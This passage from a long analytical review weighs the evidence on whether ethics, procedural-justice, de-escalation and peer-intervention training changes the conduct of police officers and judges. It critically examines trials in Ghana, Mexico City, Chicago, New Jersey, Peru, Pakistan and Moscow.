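Harris and colleagues offer three explanations for why filings returned to normal while the game results lasted. The first is that officers met resistance from superiors, such as a sergeant who expects a share of the bribes, or from the one to three colleagues who work each post with them for a week or two. The coin game doesn't involve a sergeant, so officers could still play it honestly after they gave up trying to be honest on the road.

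The evidence for this is that junior officers in the training districts were about 12 percentage points less likely to be promoted between the two surveys than those in the comparison districts. But every junior officer surveyed in the comparison districts was promoted, so those in the training districts could not have done better. About a third of the sample was junior, so the gap is roughly 11 people. If superiors were punishing honesty, trained juniors should also have done worse than untrained juniors in the same districts, but Harris and colleagues don't report whether they did. The explanation is plausible, but the promotion figures add only a little support for it.

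The second explanation is that officers needed reminders. The WhatsApp groups were busiest in the months when filings rose. Filings also rose again in February and March 2020, after the award ceremony in December, though it isn't obvious why the ceremony would take until February to affect them. The researchers didn't read the chats, because they wanted officers to talk freely. This explanation also fits poorly with the game, which officers played a year after the ceremony with no reminder of the course. Sending messages to a random half of the trainees would test the explanation cheaply.

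The third explanation is that drivers noticed the stricter enforcement and broke fewer rules or offered fewer bribes everywhere, which erased the difference between districts. Harris and colleagues consider this less likely, and they are surely right, because even at its peak, enforcement came to less than one case per officer every two months, and few drivers would have noticed.

Fear of headquarters could also explain the pattern. The head of the Ghana police had personally directed the officers to attend a course on integrity, and they may have concluded that he was watching them. They would then have filed more cases for three months, until it became clear that nothing had happened to officers who didn't. The game results and the road results are also both statistically uncertain, so the contrast between them may be smaller than it appears.

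### Bangladesh and Nigeria

A larger study in Bangladesh could have settled some of these questions. *Civil Service Reform and Anti-Corruption* (Meyer-Sahling, Mikkelsen and Schuster, 2022) presents early results from a one-day ethical leadership course in the police district of Comilla, where 1,404 officers took part. The researchers surveyed officers in June 2021, trained one group, surveyed everyone again in December and then trained the rest.

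In their cheating game, officers had ten seconds to find the missing number in each of five puzzles and earned 50 taka for each one they said they had solved. Four of the five had no solution. On average, officers claimed to have solved 2.2 of those four, and more than 80 per cent claimed at least one. Unlike the coin game, this one can be used to identify individuals who made false claims, though an officer in a hurry might honestly think he had spotted a pattern.

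The presentation gives puzzle results only for the first survey. The only effect of training it reports is a greater willingness to decline gifts, and the researchers were still cleaning the data behind that result. When asked about excuses for unethical behaviour, only 39 per cent of officers gave the same answer in June and December. With opinions this unstable, a before-and-after survey with no comparison group would be nearly useless for measuring the effect of training.

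Later accounts are more confident but no more detailed. The research programme that funded the study reports, in GI ACE's *Civil service reform and anti-corruption*, a decrease in unethical behaviour among the trained officers, without giving its size or how the team measured it. The University of Nottingham's *Anti-Corruption, Ethics and Integrity Management in the Global South* refers to "robust evidence" and describes plans to extend the training to the whole country. Without a final paper, that is a thin basis for a national programme, especially since GI ACE also reports that an earlier survey of 23,000 public servants in ten countries found no correlation between ethics training and lower corruption. (The survey isn't strong evidence against training, because the most corrupt agencies may buy the most courses.)

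The Nigerian studies are weaker still. *Promoting ethical behaviour and preventing wrongdoing in organisations* (McDowall, Quinton and colleagues, 2015), a review for the College of Policing in England and Wales, describes two by Aremu and colleagues. In the first, from 2009, some of the 200 officers studied attended six weeks of sessions meant to convince them that they controlled their choices. Afterwards they were less accepting of corruption on a 20-item questionnaire, with questions such as whether officers may accept gifts. The second, from 2011, divided 300 officers between that course, a course on confidence in their abilities, and no course. Both courses improved attitudes.

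Aremu and colleagues did not randomly assign officers or measure their conduct in either study. McDowall and colleagues also cite a review of 136 studies in which people's past behaviour predicted their ethical choices at work better than their stated intentions did. The first Nigerian course reportedly worked better on senior officers, whereas the Ghanaian one seemed to work better on juniors, so the evidence on whom to train is still inconsistent.

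### Believing that everyone else has changed

An experiment with law students in Ukraine also raises doubt about whether the lessons themselves matter. Borcan, Grabher-Meyer and colleagues (2023) first reported it in *Right in the Middle*, and Grabher-Meyer (2025) gives a later version in *Anti-corruption and compliance policies*. The researchers randomly assigned students to an integrity course or no course. All the students then played a bribery game as go-betweens who could help a corrupt deal along, and the researchers told a random subset of them that most of their peers had taken the course.

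The course alone had little effect on behaviour. Students who were told that most of their peers had taken it behaved more honestly, whether or not they had taken it themselves. They overestimated how much the course had improved the others and adjusted their own behaviour to match. Harris and colleagues summarise the 2023 version as showing that training works only when students know that most of their peers have had it. That summary is more favourable to training than the later account above, which attributes the improvement almost entirely to telling students about their peers.

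The second day of the Ghana course also tried to convince officers that their colleagues were ready to change. But officers who attended did not benefit more when more of their district colleagues had also attended. Untrained officers with more trained colleagues did claim fewer tails, as one would expect from the Ukrainian result, but this finding is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

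The students could rely only on what the researchers told them, and they played the game once, whereas traffic officers watch each other work every day. If a police force announced that most of its officers had taken an integrity course, the announcement might improve conduct for a few weeks, until officers saw their partners taking bribes again.

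## Training police in fairness, restraint and stopping colleagues

Police violence and rudeness are easier to study than bribery, which the researchers in Ghana had to infer from coin flips and case files. People whom an officer insults or hits have a reason to complain, so this misconduct is more likely to be detected than a bribe that benefits both sides. Some states also require officers to report their own use of force, and New Jersey requires the report within 24 hours. Observers in patrol cars can record how officers talk to people, but few officers would take a bribe in front of an observer.

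Political pressure has pushed research in the same direction. Police killings of unarmed Black men in the United States set off nationwide protests. Legislators and police chiefs responded by adopting new training, often before anyone had tested it.

These results apply only partly to corruption. An officer who shouts at a driver usually earns nothing by it, so a course doesn't have to persuade him to give up income. He may also be reacting within seconds and under stress, in which case a well-rehearsed alternative could be most of what he needs. Neither is true of a traffic officer who takes a $20 bribe several times a week. Fairness and restraint should therefore be easier to teach than refusing bribes. If courses fail to improve them, there is little reason to expect training to reduce bribery, but even courses that do improve them may not reduce bribery.

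### Three days in Mexico City

Procedural justice means treating people with respect and neutrality, listening to them and explaining decisions. Its advocates argue that people care about how an officer reaches a decision as well as the decision itself. A driver who gets to tell her side and hears why she is being fined should be less likely to argue, so the officer has less reason to use force.

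Canales, Santini and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*, tested a three-day course in a trial with 1,854 Mexico City officers. They sorted 60 police sectors into similar pairs and randomly chose one sector in each pair for training. About 89 per cent of the 966 officers assigned to the course attended, in groups of 20 or fewer. The facilitators spent the first third of the course letting officers talk about their frustrations with the public, because a pilot had shown that officers would not open up otherwise. The officers then learned the principles of procedural justice and practised them in role plays. Afterwards they got a pocket card and five weekly text messages.

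On a survey about 80 days later, officers who had taken the course scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on attitudes towards procedural justice. The more valuable test came three to twelve months after the course, when pairs of actors approached 488 of the officers in the street. In one scene, an actor accused the other of loitering and photographing cars and houses. In the second, an actor accused a transgender woman of indecent exposure. Hidden devices recorded the officers, who did not know that the encounters were staged, and the actors did not know which officers had taken the course.

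Trained officers scored about 4 per cent higher on an overall index of fair behaviour, or 0.21 standard deviations. They scored 25 per cent lower on an index of bad behaviour, such as mocking people, interrupting them or raising one's voice to intimidate them. The second percentage is large partly because untrained officers averaged only 0.57 on a scale that runs to 5.15. The evidence is fairly strong for the fall in bad behaviour (p = 0.017) and weaker for the gain in overall fairness, where p-values ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 depending on what else the researchers adjusted for.

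This is still some of the best evidence that a course can change how police officers behave when they don't know that anyone is checking. But the actors kept the scenes calm for safety, so the study doesn't show how the officers would treat someone who tried to hit them. In sectors with more crime, training improved officers' attitudes about as much as elsewhere but had no measurable effect on their behaviour. Behaviour also improved only among officers who had started with more goodwill towards the public, which resembles the Ghanaian finding about officers who had joined to serve the community. If both patterns are real, the course did least for the officers whose conduct probably worries police chiefs most. But Canales and colleagues split the officers by many characteristics, so either pattern could be due to chance.

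Canales and colleagues also conclude that the course worked better when officers' managers had taken it too. Attitude scores rose by 0.20 points on a five-point scale among officers whose managers had taken the course and by 0.16 points among the others, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.16). The idea is plausible, since a sergeant who rewards only arrests can undo what officers learned about listening, but this trial provides little evidence for it.

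### Five days at crime hot spots

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested a more intensive course in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They chose 120 hot spots, which were high-crime residential street segments, and 28 officers to patrol them. Half of the officers took a 40-hour course over five days, with a one-hour refresher about three months later. The others had a half-day session on patrol tactics and data collection. The researchers assigned both the officers and the streets at random, and the patrols lasted nine months.

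Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts and coded 508 interactions with the public. The trained officers behaved more fairly (by 0.39 standard deviations) and were disrespectful less often (by 0.51). They also made over 60 per cent fewer arrests. Residents of the streets they patrolled became less likely than residents of comparison streets to say the police harassed people or used too much force. Residents' views of police legitimacy did not change detectably, although advocates of procedural justice expect fair treatment to improve them.

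These effects are larger than those in Mexico City, and the longer course may be the reason. But the American officers knew that an observer was sitting in the car, and the trained ones had just spent a week learning what good behaviour looked like. Weisburd and colleagues also encouraged the trained officers to build trust as well as reduce crime, while the other group's instructions covered only crime. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from what the officers thought their job was, which a chief could change with a written instruction instead of a course.

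Only 14 officers took the course, so a few unusual ones could have shifted the averages. The researchers also analysed observed behaviour and residents' opinions with one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement and halve the p-value. With an ordinary two-sided test, the p-value for excessive force would be about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The results for observed fairness, disrespect and perceived harassment would still be statistically significant.

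The fall in arrests might mean that officers made fewer unnecessary arrests or that they ignored offences. Recorded crime fell by 14 per cent relative to the comparison streets, which seems to favour the first explanation. However, police officers write the crime reports, and officers who make fewer arrests may also write fewer reports. Residents' calls about crime depend less on what officers do, and they fell by only 9 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Weisburd and colleagues reply that recorded crime fell by more than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests in either group. This is a reasonable point, although the differences between cities were not significant either. There was at least no sign in the trial that gentler policing let crime rise.

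### How the Chicago result shrank

For a while the most influential evidence for procedural justice training came from Chicago, where the police department put thousands of officers through a one-day course. The department could not train everyone at once, so it assigned training dates at random, and officers still waiting served as the comparison group. In 2020 Wood, Tyler and Papachristos reported that the course had cut complaints by 10 per cent and use of force by 6.4 per cent over two years, which would be a large effect for one day of training.

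The economists Jonathan Roth and Pedro Sant'Anna then worked with the original team to re-analyse the data. In *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021), Roth and Sant'Anna explain that the original analysis had not allowed for differences in the size of the groups trained each month. In the data they used, the groups ranged from 3 to 575 officers.

Suppose, for example, that 400 officers have just taken the course and 100 are still waiting. Officers in both groups had averaged 0.1 complaints a month, so the groups had monthly totals of 40 and 10. Complaints then fall by a fifth across the city for an unrelated reason, to 32 and 8. The total has fallen by eight in the trained group and by two in the waiting group, so someone comparing the totals would credit the course with preventing six complaints. But the rate per officer fell from 0.10 to 0.08 in both groups, so the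 course had no effect.

Wood, Tyler and colleagues (2021) published the corrected results in *Revised findings for "Procedural justice training reduces police use of force"*. Most estimates still pointed to meaningful reductions in misconduct, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals (the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data) typically included zero or very small effects. The researchers concluded that the course may have reduced force, but they found no statistically significant evidence that it reduced complaints, including those that investigators upheld.

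The corrected analysis was too imprecise to show whether the course worked. Roth and Sant'Anna ran simulations using the records of 5,537 Chicago officers. Their figures imply that the method used for the correction could estimate the effect only to within about 50 complaints a month either way across all those officers, so it would usually have missed a real fall of 30 a month. They propose a more precise method that roughly halves the margin, to about 26, provided that the training dates were random. They left out officers in the pilot and in special units, whom the department had trained in large batches without following the random assignment.

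Statisticians still use the Chicago data to try out new methods. *Fit CATE Once* (2026) reports effects on complaints, upheld complaints and use of force in some groups of officers one quarter after training. For example, it finds an effect on force among officers trained in the third quarter of 2012 (p = 0.029). But it also counts a p-value of 0.081 as a detection, and it runs so many tests that scattered effects in single quarters are weak evidence for the 2020 claim.

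Published accounts of the rollout differ even on basic facts. *Optimizing precision in stepped-wedge designs via machine learning and quadratic inference functions* (2026) describes the 5,537 officers as equally randomised across 72 months. In Roth and Sant'Anna's data, training began in month 17 and the officers fell into 47 groups, whose very unequal sizes caused the original error.

Complaints are also a flawed measure of whether this type of course works. An officer who politely searches a car without grounds may draw fewer complaints than one who does it rudely. Training could therefore lower complaints by making officers more polite, even if they carry out just as many unlawful searches. A better test would also include a review of whether the searches were lawful.

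### Slowing down decisions

Other courses try to improve officers' judgment. An officer who sees a man reach into his jacket may assume the man has a gun, when he could be reaching for his identity card. In a later Chicago trial, *A Cognitive View of Policing* (2025), Dube, MacArthur and Shah randomly assigned 2,070 officers to training or to a comparison group. The training taught officers to consider other explanations for what they saw before they acted. Compared with the other group, trained officers used less force, made fewer discretionary arrests and were injured less often on duty, but were just as active.

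The data on officer injuries and activity levels make this result more convincing than a fall in force reports alone would be. Officers write their own force reports, so trained officers could file fewer of them without using less force, but that would not make the officers safer. They could also avoid trouble by staying in their cars, but then their activity levels would fall.

De-escalation training has a similar aim. Officers learn to keep their distance, ask questions and listen, which gives them more time and more options. In *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (2025), Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues at the American Institutes for Research describe Goh's study of Camden, New Jersey, where the department's use of force fell by 40 per cent. Yet Goh found no effect when comparing individual officers. Trained officers may have influenced the others, or something else may have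 changed in the department. The second explanation is plausible because Camden had recently dissolved its police department and built a new one. Jefferys and colleagues report that randomised trials by Engel and colleagues in 2022 and White and colleagues in 2023 found similar reductions, which makes it less likely that the fall was peculiar to Camden.

### What the pooled studies say

Jefferys and colleagues screened 4,510 records for American studies of any reform meant to reduce police use of force or complaints. Eighteen studies were rigorous enough to include, and half were randomised trials. The table gives the average effects and their prediction intervals, the ranges in which the effect of a similar new programme would probably fall.

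| Outcome | Average change | 95% confidence interval | Range for a new programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force | −11% | −25% to +5% | −35% to +22% |
| Complaints | −18% | −39% to +12% | −43% to +22% |

Neither average is statistically significant. A police chief could reasonably conclude from the table that reform is more likely to help than harm, but that a particular programme might well do nothing and could increase the use of force.

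The pooled averages are of limited use as evidence about training, because ten of the 18 studies tested body-worn cameras and only five tested training. The review also left out studies that measured only attitudes. That rule is sensible, but it excludes much of the research on implicit bias courses and on crisis intervention.

In the review, force and complaints fell by 31 per cent in the two studies where officers or departments chose to take part, but did not change significantly in the ten where participation was compulsory. (Jefferys and colleagues print the compulsory figure as −0.1 per cent, but this may be an error, because its interval of −27 to +16 per cent centres nearer to −8.) Both volunteer studies were randomised trials, so the comparison groups also included keen officers, and their keenness alone cannot explain the fall. Training may work better on people who want it, but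 there were only two volunteer studies, and their estimate does not differ significantly from the compulsory one.

If motivation does matter, a course that works when a department tests it on volunteers may not work on the officers the department most needs to reach, who are unlikely to volunteer.

### Practising how to stop a colleague

Unlike the courses described so far, which try to improve the officer who might do wrong, peer intervention training teaches colleagues to step in. The New Orleans police developed an early programme called EPIC (Ethical Policing Is Courageous). Georgetown University's ABLE (Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement) grew out of it and has spread to many other departments.

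Suppose an officer has handcuffed a man after a chase and is still kneeling on his back. His partner sees the danger but says nothing, perhaps because she is junior or because the other officers seem untroubled. To prepare officers for such situations, trainers explain why bystanders stay silent, then have officers rehearse what to say and do. The partner might start with a question ("Shall I take over?"), then warn him, then tell him directly to stop, and finally pull him off the man. Officers also practise accepting intervention without taking offence.

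Training officers to stop a colleague's misconduct doesn't depend on the violent officer having learned anything from it. His partner can step in before he harms anyone, when there is nothing yet to report. Trainers can also present stepping in as a form of loyalty, since it may save the colleague's career.

Until recently, there was almost no evidence on whether the training changed officers' conduct. Researchers mostly asked officers whether they liked the training and would be willing to intervene. A 2022 study looked at behaviour and found no effect on complaints, use of force or referrals to the department's early intervention programme, although the pandemic disrupted the study period.

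### Better attitudes and no less force in New Jersey

A much larger test followed in New Jersey, where the attorney general announced in December 2020 that every officer in the state would take both ABLE and a de-escalation course called ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics). The state also tightened its rules on the use of force and created a single public database of use-of-force reports. The changes covered more than 500 police departments and about 31,000 officers.

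Isaza, Motz and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Police Reforms in New Jersey*, surveyed officers just before and just after the courses, and again one and two years later. Officers liked the training and thought that their superiors supported it. After ABLE, they were less tolerant of misconduct and said they were more likely to step in when a colleague did something wrong. Some of the gains faded over the next two years. The surveys before and after training drew between 12,623 and 17,036 responses, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes. A bigger concern is that officers who had just spent a day being told to intervene may have given the answers they knew the trainers wanted.

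Corsaro, Isaza and colleagues (2025), in a second report also titled *Examining Police Reforms in New Jersey*, looked at what officers did. Departments finished training at different times, so the researchers could compare force before and after each change. They found no change in total force six, nine or twelve months after either course. Force against Hispanic people rose at nine and twelve months, and injuries to members of the public rose modestly at twelve. When they compared the year before the full package of training and policy with the year after, the figures were worse:

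| Outcome | Change after the full package |
|---|---|
| Reports of force | +9.5% |
| Injuries to officers | +15.4% |
| Injuries to members of the public | +21.5% |

The force reports do not establish that the training made officers more violent, because every department had to take part, which left no untrained group for comparison. The police were also busier, with arrests for serious offences rising by 15.8 per cent between 2022 and 2023. The state recorded 0.73 force reports per serious-offence arrest in 2021 and 0.62 in 2023, a fall of about 16 per cent. This is a rough measure, because officers also use force in encounters unrelated to serious offences. The state also changed its reporting system in October 2020, and better record-keeping could have raised the counts.

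Another possibility, suggested by Corsaro and colleagues, is that officers used more low-level force to avoid the kinds that maim or kill. The researchers could not measure severity, so nobody can rule this out. But injuries to the public rose, which counts against this explanation because milder force should have injured fewer people.

Results for individual departments give the training little more support. Only 27 departments had enough force reports, and a stable enough earlier record, for the researchers to track each one over time. Most showed no meaningful change in use of force, and among the few that did, increases outnumbered decreases. Use of force rose between 2018 and 2024 in Camden, the site of the earlier 40 per cent fall and one of four departments the researchers examined closely.

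Departments in counties that taught ABLE more faithfully were less likely to have high rates of injury to the public, even after the researchers allowed for arrests and local conditions. But these departments already had fewer injuries before the training, and calm, well-run departments may find it easier to teach a course properly. The quality of ICAT teaching made no detectable difference.

New Jersey arguably tested rushed, statewide delivery more than it tested ABLE or ICAT at their best. The National Policing Institute's *How New Jersey's New Use of Force Policies Are Impacting Officer Training* reports from interviews that teaching was inconsistent, and that police executives commonly described problems with support and resources. The courses might therefore work better when taught well, but a government that mandates them is unlikely to achieve that, because mandatory training for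 31,000 officers will usually be rushed and uneven.

Complaints from the public are inconclusive. Complaints of improper force fell by 9 per cent in 2023, to 789, but Corsaro and colleagues had only three years of data. Investigators upheld 19 of the 2,504 such complaints made in those years, or under 1 per cent. Either nearly all of the complaints were unfounded or hard to prove, or internal investigators rarely find against their colleagues, in which case officers who ignore their training have little to fear from a complaint.

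### How long the effects last, and whether they would reach bribery

The Mexico City trial provides the best evidence that training can have a lasting effect on conduct, because actors approached officers three to twelve months after a three-day course. The results are pooled, so they can't show whether officers behaved as well in the twelfth month as in the third. At the American hot spots, the officers who behaved better also had a refresher, extra supervision and a special assignment, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would have lasted after those ended. The relative fall in recorded crime was no longer statistically significant in the six months after the patrols. Among courses that reduced recorded force, decision training and de-escalation have better support than a day of procedural justice training. None of these trials shows that a single course improves conduct for several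 years, so a department that buys one should probably budget for repeating it.

Peer intervention is likely to be harder to use against bribery than against violence, even though an honest partner can see bribes that auditors can't. An officer who stops her partner from beating someone costs him no money and may save his job. If she stops him from taking $20 from a driver, he loses the $20, and she loses her share if they normally split the money, so she can't easily present it as a favour. And if abusive or corrupt officers tend to cluster together, an officer's partner will often be the person least likely to object.

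The method looks more promising in forces where only a few officers are corrupt. There, a corrupt officer will often work beside someone who gains nothing from a bribe and risks being blamed for it. Rehearsing a sentence like "Write him the ticket, I'm not losing my job over this" might do some good, mainly because a partner who hears it knows he has a witness.

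## Training for judges

Judges' decisions are easier to study than police officers' because judges record them, often with reasons, while a traffic officer leaves no record of the drivers he let go. Many courts also assign cases at random, so researchers can compare what different judges do with similar cases.

A course might change how judges rule without making them less likely to take bribes. Suppose a judge begins to rule against environmental regulators more often. A course may have persuaded her that regulation costs too much, or a factory owner may be paying her. Her rulings could look the same either way, but she is corrupt only if she is being paid.

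### The Manne economics course

The best evidence that a course can change rulings comes from the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges in the United States. The legal scholar Henry Manne founded it in 1976 to teach judges law and economics, an approach that assesses legal rules by their costs, benefits and incentives. Almost half of federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) found that judges who took the course used more economic language, ruled against regulators more often and gave harsher criminal sentences.

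The course lasted three weeks at first and never less than two. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and let judges bring their families, but classes sometimes ran from nine in the morning until ten at night. Economists such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson lectured, and the topics included supply and demand, property rights, regulation and basic statistics. Any federal judge could apply, and the organisers admitted them in the order they applied. Judges appointed by presidents of both parties attended, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the liberal Supreme Court justice.

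Ash and colleagues compared the change in each judge's decisions after the course with the change among colleagues in the same court and year who attended at other times. If a judge voted against regulators in 40 per cent of cases before the course and 60 per cent after it, while her colleagues went from 40 to 45 per cent, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points. The researchers left out judges who never attended, because their rulings were already different and changing at a different rate. Courts assign most cases at random, so a change in the mix of cases is unlikely to explain the results.

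This table gives the main estimates from Ash and colleagues' October 2024 manuscript. An estimate about twice as large as its standard error is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Change after the course | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal court opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.13 |
| Appeal court votes against labour and environmental regulators | +16 points | 7 |
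| Trial judges giving a prison sentence | +6 points | 3 |
| Conservative votes in economic cases, within six years | +30 points | 13 |
| Conservative votes in economic cases, all years | +5 points | 7 |
| Conservative votes in other cases, within six years | +6 points | 7 |

The change in language faded over time, but the change in votes against regulators did not. The starting rate for the 16-point rise is unclear. An appendix gives the average rate of votes against these regulators as 87 per cent, which would leave little room for such a rise, so the label may be reversed and 87 per cent may be the rate of votes in their favour.

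Some of the paper's conclusions go further than its estimates support. Prison sentences rose by 8 points for non-drug crimes and by about 5 for drug crimes, and Ash and colleagues link the difference to lecturers like Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs. But a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. They also calculate that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative rulings since the 1970s. They multiply a 5-point effect by the 40 per cent of appeal judges who attended, which gives 2 points of the 20-point rise. The 5-point effect has a standard error of 7, so the true share could easily be zero.

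### Were the judges already changing?

Judges chose when to apply, so the same results could have appeared even if the course had no effect. A judge who had grown impatient with regulators might have signed up for that reason and would have voted against them more often anyway.

The admissions rule makes this less likely. From 1977 until the late 1980s, the course had more applicants than places, and the organisers moved late applicants to later sessions. A judge who suddenly became interested in economics couldn't be sure of getting in that year. Among judges who attended, the party of the president who appointed them did not predict when they went, although older judges tended to go earlier. The effects on language and on votes against regulators were also at least as large before 1987, when the queue mattered most.

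But the queue for places only guards against the possibility that judges enrolled after a sudden change of mind. A judge who had been turning against regulators for five years would still be doing so after waiting another year for a place. In the three years before they attended, judges were already voting against regulators increasingly often. When Ash et al. adjust for how many of a judge's colleagues had taken the course, this earlier trend disappears but the effect of the course remains. They found no such earlier trend in judges' use of economic language. They accept that they cannot fully rule out that judges attended when their views were already shifting.

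The results also depend on how the researchers weight the data. They gave each year of a judge's work equal weight, however many cases the judge heard that year. When they weighted every case equally instead, the effects on language and on votes against regulators were no longer reliable. They suggest this is partly because the course had the most effect in its early years, when courts heard fewer cases. The course probably changed how judges wrote, and quite likely how they voted, but the estimate of 16 points may be too high.

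### Who designs the course and who pays

Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the course's funding. Manne recalled asking eleven large companies for $10,000 each, in letters that dwelt on antitrust law, which limits monopolies. Ten paid within a few weeks and the last soon after. In 1980 the *Washington Post* reported that the course had 105 corporate contributors, and that at almost any time some of them had cases before a federal judge.

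These companies could benefit without anyone bribing a judge. The judges seem to have sincerely believed what they learned, and nothing in the course was outside mainstream economics. The teaching still leaned one way. Liberal economists also lectured, but mostly on uncontroversial topics. George Priest, a regular instructor, remarked that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". Someone who checked only the list of lecturers would have missed this bias.

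The course may have made its graduates better judges. Ash and colleagues cite a study by Baye and Wright (2011), which found that parties were less likely to appeal against antitrust decisions by judges with economics training. The organisers also did not plan every effect, as sentences became harsher even though the course taught little criminal law. But the votes on labour and environmental regulation moved in the direction that business donors would have wanted. A government could also use an integrity course to influence judges, for example by teaching them that ruling against ministers is disloyal. Courts should pay for training from public funds and publish the teaching materials.

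The Manne course also had advantages over a course against bribery. It gave judges a method they could apply to any close case without losing anything by it. Federal judges have life tenure, so no superior could punish them for using the method, whereas a sergeant who expects a share of the bribes can punish a Ghanaian traffic officer for refusing them.

### Experiments in Peru and Pakistan

Chen, Ramos-Maqueda and Silveira (2024), in *Bureaucratic Training and State Capacity*, describe what they believe is the first randomised trial of training for judges. The trial took place in 2020 at Peru's judicial academy, where 604 judges and prosecutors were taking an eight-month online programme required for promotion. One of its nine four-week courses was on ethics.

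The researchers randomly chose about half of the classes in each course and had a teaching specialist coach the instructors. The specialist watched the first day of classes, met the instructor for half an hour to agree on improvements, and came back for the second day two weeks later. Students in the coached classes got final grades 0.13 standard deviations higher. Because the researchers did not randomise who took the programme, the trial shows whether better teaching helps, but not whether the programme is better than no training.

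Chen and colleagues then looked at what the judges did in court the following year. They estimated the difference between judges whose instructors had all received coaching and judges whose instructors had received none:

| Outcome in 2021 | Average | Estimated effect of coaching | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that were verdicts on the merits | 32% | +13.5 points | 158 |
| Share of meetings requested by litigants that took place | 68% | +28 points | 44 |
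| Cases resolved per case filed | 0.49 | No detectable change | 149 |

These effects are surprisingly large for coaching that raised grades so little. The result for meetings comes from only 44 judges, and an effect close to zero would also fit the data. Chen and colleagues added meetings as an outcome after registering their plan. They had planned to study appeals, reversals and the length of cases, but the court data did not allow it. More verdicts may mean that judges looked into cases more thoroughly, as the researchers argue, although some cases deserve dismissal on procedural grounds.

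None of the outcomes measures honesty, although 68 per cent of Peruvians said in a 2018 survey that most or all judges were corrupt. A judge who sells verdicts still has to issue them, and might welcome meeting more litigants.

The Pakistani experiment is weaker. Kayani and Shah (2026, *Strengthening Judicial Independence*) gave judges in Sindh province four hours of online economics teaching over two days in December 2025. All 167 judges first took a test of economic and legal reasoning. A random half then took a multiple-choice test of "judicial rationality" before the teaching, and the other half took it afterwards.

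Judges who took the second test after the teaching scored about 9 percentile points higher, after adjusting for their first test scores. Kayani and Shah scored the answers with three statistical models, and the gain was significant at the usual 0.05 level in only one of them. They report no significant causal effect in their introduction but accept in their results section that there was one.

The gain might not come from the teaching. About 30 per cent of the judges due to take the test after the teaching never submitted it, compared with 19 per cent of the others, and those who did submit it may have been keener. The two groups also took the test on different days, so judges who had finished it could have told colleagues what was in it. Kayani and Shah recommend that judicial academies add economics to their curriculum, but a short test with no data on rulings is weak support for that.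 Despite the paper's title, they did not measure independence, and they list ethical judgment as a subject for later research.

### Ethics courses for judges remain untested

No published evaluation of an ethics course for judges appears to have measured the judges' conduct afterwards, although an obscure one may exist. Chen and colleagues found few earlier studies of judicial training of any kind, and the two they cite are about economics courses in the United States.

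Even a wealthy court system may not check whether its training works. GAO's *Federal Judiciary* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the federal courts had never evaluated how they handle harassment, discrimination and similar misconduct among their more than 30,000 employees, and had no measures of whether their efforts were working. None of the training materials explained the range of possible penalties, an omission the courts began to correct in early 2025. GAO's recommendations to evaluate the courts' policies were still open that July.

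OPB's *Judicial system fails at policing workplace misconduct, study finds* (2024) reports that judges don't have to attend the training. The study behind that article found that the system depends on individuals' good character and that nobody monitors the results, according to a summary by the office of U.S. Rep. Torres.

Employees filed only 17 complaints against judges in three years, but a young clerk may be unwilling to accuse someone whose recommendation she needs. The judiciary's Workplace Conduct Working Group (2025) plans regular staff surveys, which could detect unreported misconduct. If the courts introduced new training in some districts before others, researchers could use the same surveys to test whether it works.

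### Inferring corruption from judges' cars

Bribery is harder to detect in a staff survey, but researchers have estimated it from public records. *Corruption and Property Rights* (Szakonyi and Gans-Morse, 2024), a preliminary draft, studies 366 judges in the commercial courts of Moscow and the surrounding region. Russian judges must declare their families' income, property and vehicles every year. The researchers compared these declarations with insurance records and leaked traffic police data on luxury cars.

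A judge was flagged as probably corrupt if the family owned a luxury car it had not declared, or if its declared cars were worth on average more than twice its annual income. Forty-two judges, or 11.5 per cent, met at least one of these criteria.

The researchers then tested whether the flagged judges ruled differently. Both courts use software that assigns cases largely at random, so flagged judges should get much the same cases as their colleagues. In about 110,000 disputes between private firms and the government, flagged judges showed no overall bias. But in the 3,923 disputes over more than $1 million, firms won about 9 percentage points more often before flagged judges. We would expect this if firms pay bribes only when enough money is at stake. The firms that benefited were more likely to have a bad reputation, such as a place on an official list of dishonest suppliers.

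The 9-point figure may be too high, because the researchers chose the $1 million threshold after seeing where the bias began to show. In a model where the bias grows steadily with the size of the claim, it is about 4 points for a $1 million case and 6 points for a $10 million one. The flags also caught only about two of the ten judges who had publicly faced investigation or prosecution for corruption. They would miss a corrupt judge who keeps cash at home and lives modestly, and they might catch an honest judge who receives money from a relative. Such errors make the flags too unreliable for accusing individual judges, but they would tend to hide a difference between the two groups of judges rather than create one.

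Researchers can also study benefits that governments give judges openly. A summary from AMSE, the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, describes a study of Pakistani judges who received real estate from the federal government at different times. Kayani and Shah cite work by Mehmood and Ali that links such favours to more rulings for the government and fewer decisions on the merits. Researchers can use court records to test other reforms too, such as a change in who appoints judges. In *Judicial Independence and Development*, Mehmood found fewer rulings for Pakistan's government after such a change.

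A ministry could test an ethics course the same way, by sending a random half of its judges on the course and comparing how both halves later ruled in high-value cases. Rulings would be a better outcome to measure than declarations, because a course that covers disclosure rules might only teach corrupt judges to hide assets such as cars more carefully.

The trial would have to be large. If half of the Moscow judges had taken a course, each group would have included only about 21 of the flagged judges. The standard error of the 9-point estimate is 2.8 points, and comparing two groups half the size would roughly double it, to 5.6. Even a course that removed the bias completely would fail to produce a statistically significant result more often than not. A larger trial could use the rulings that Russia publishes from commercial courts in all of its regions, but Szakonyi and Gans-Morse had detailed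 data on judges' wealth only for Moscow and its surroundings.

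## Ethics training for regulators, financial advisers and compliance staff

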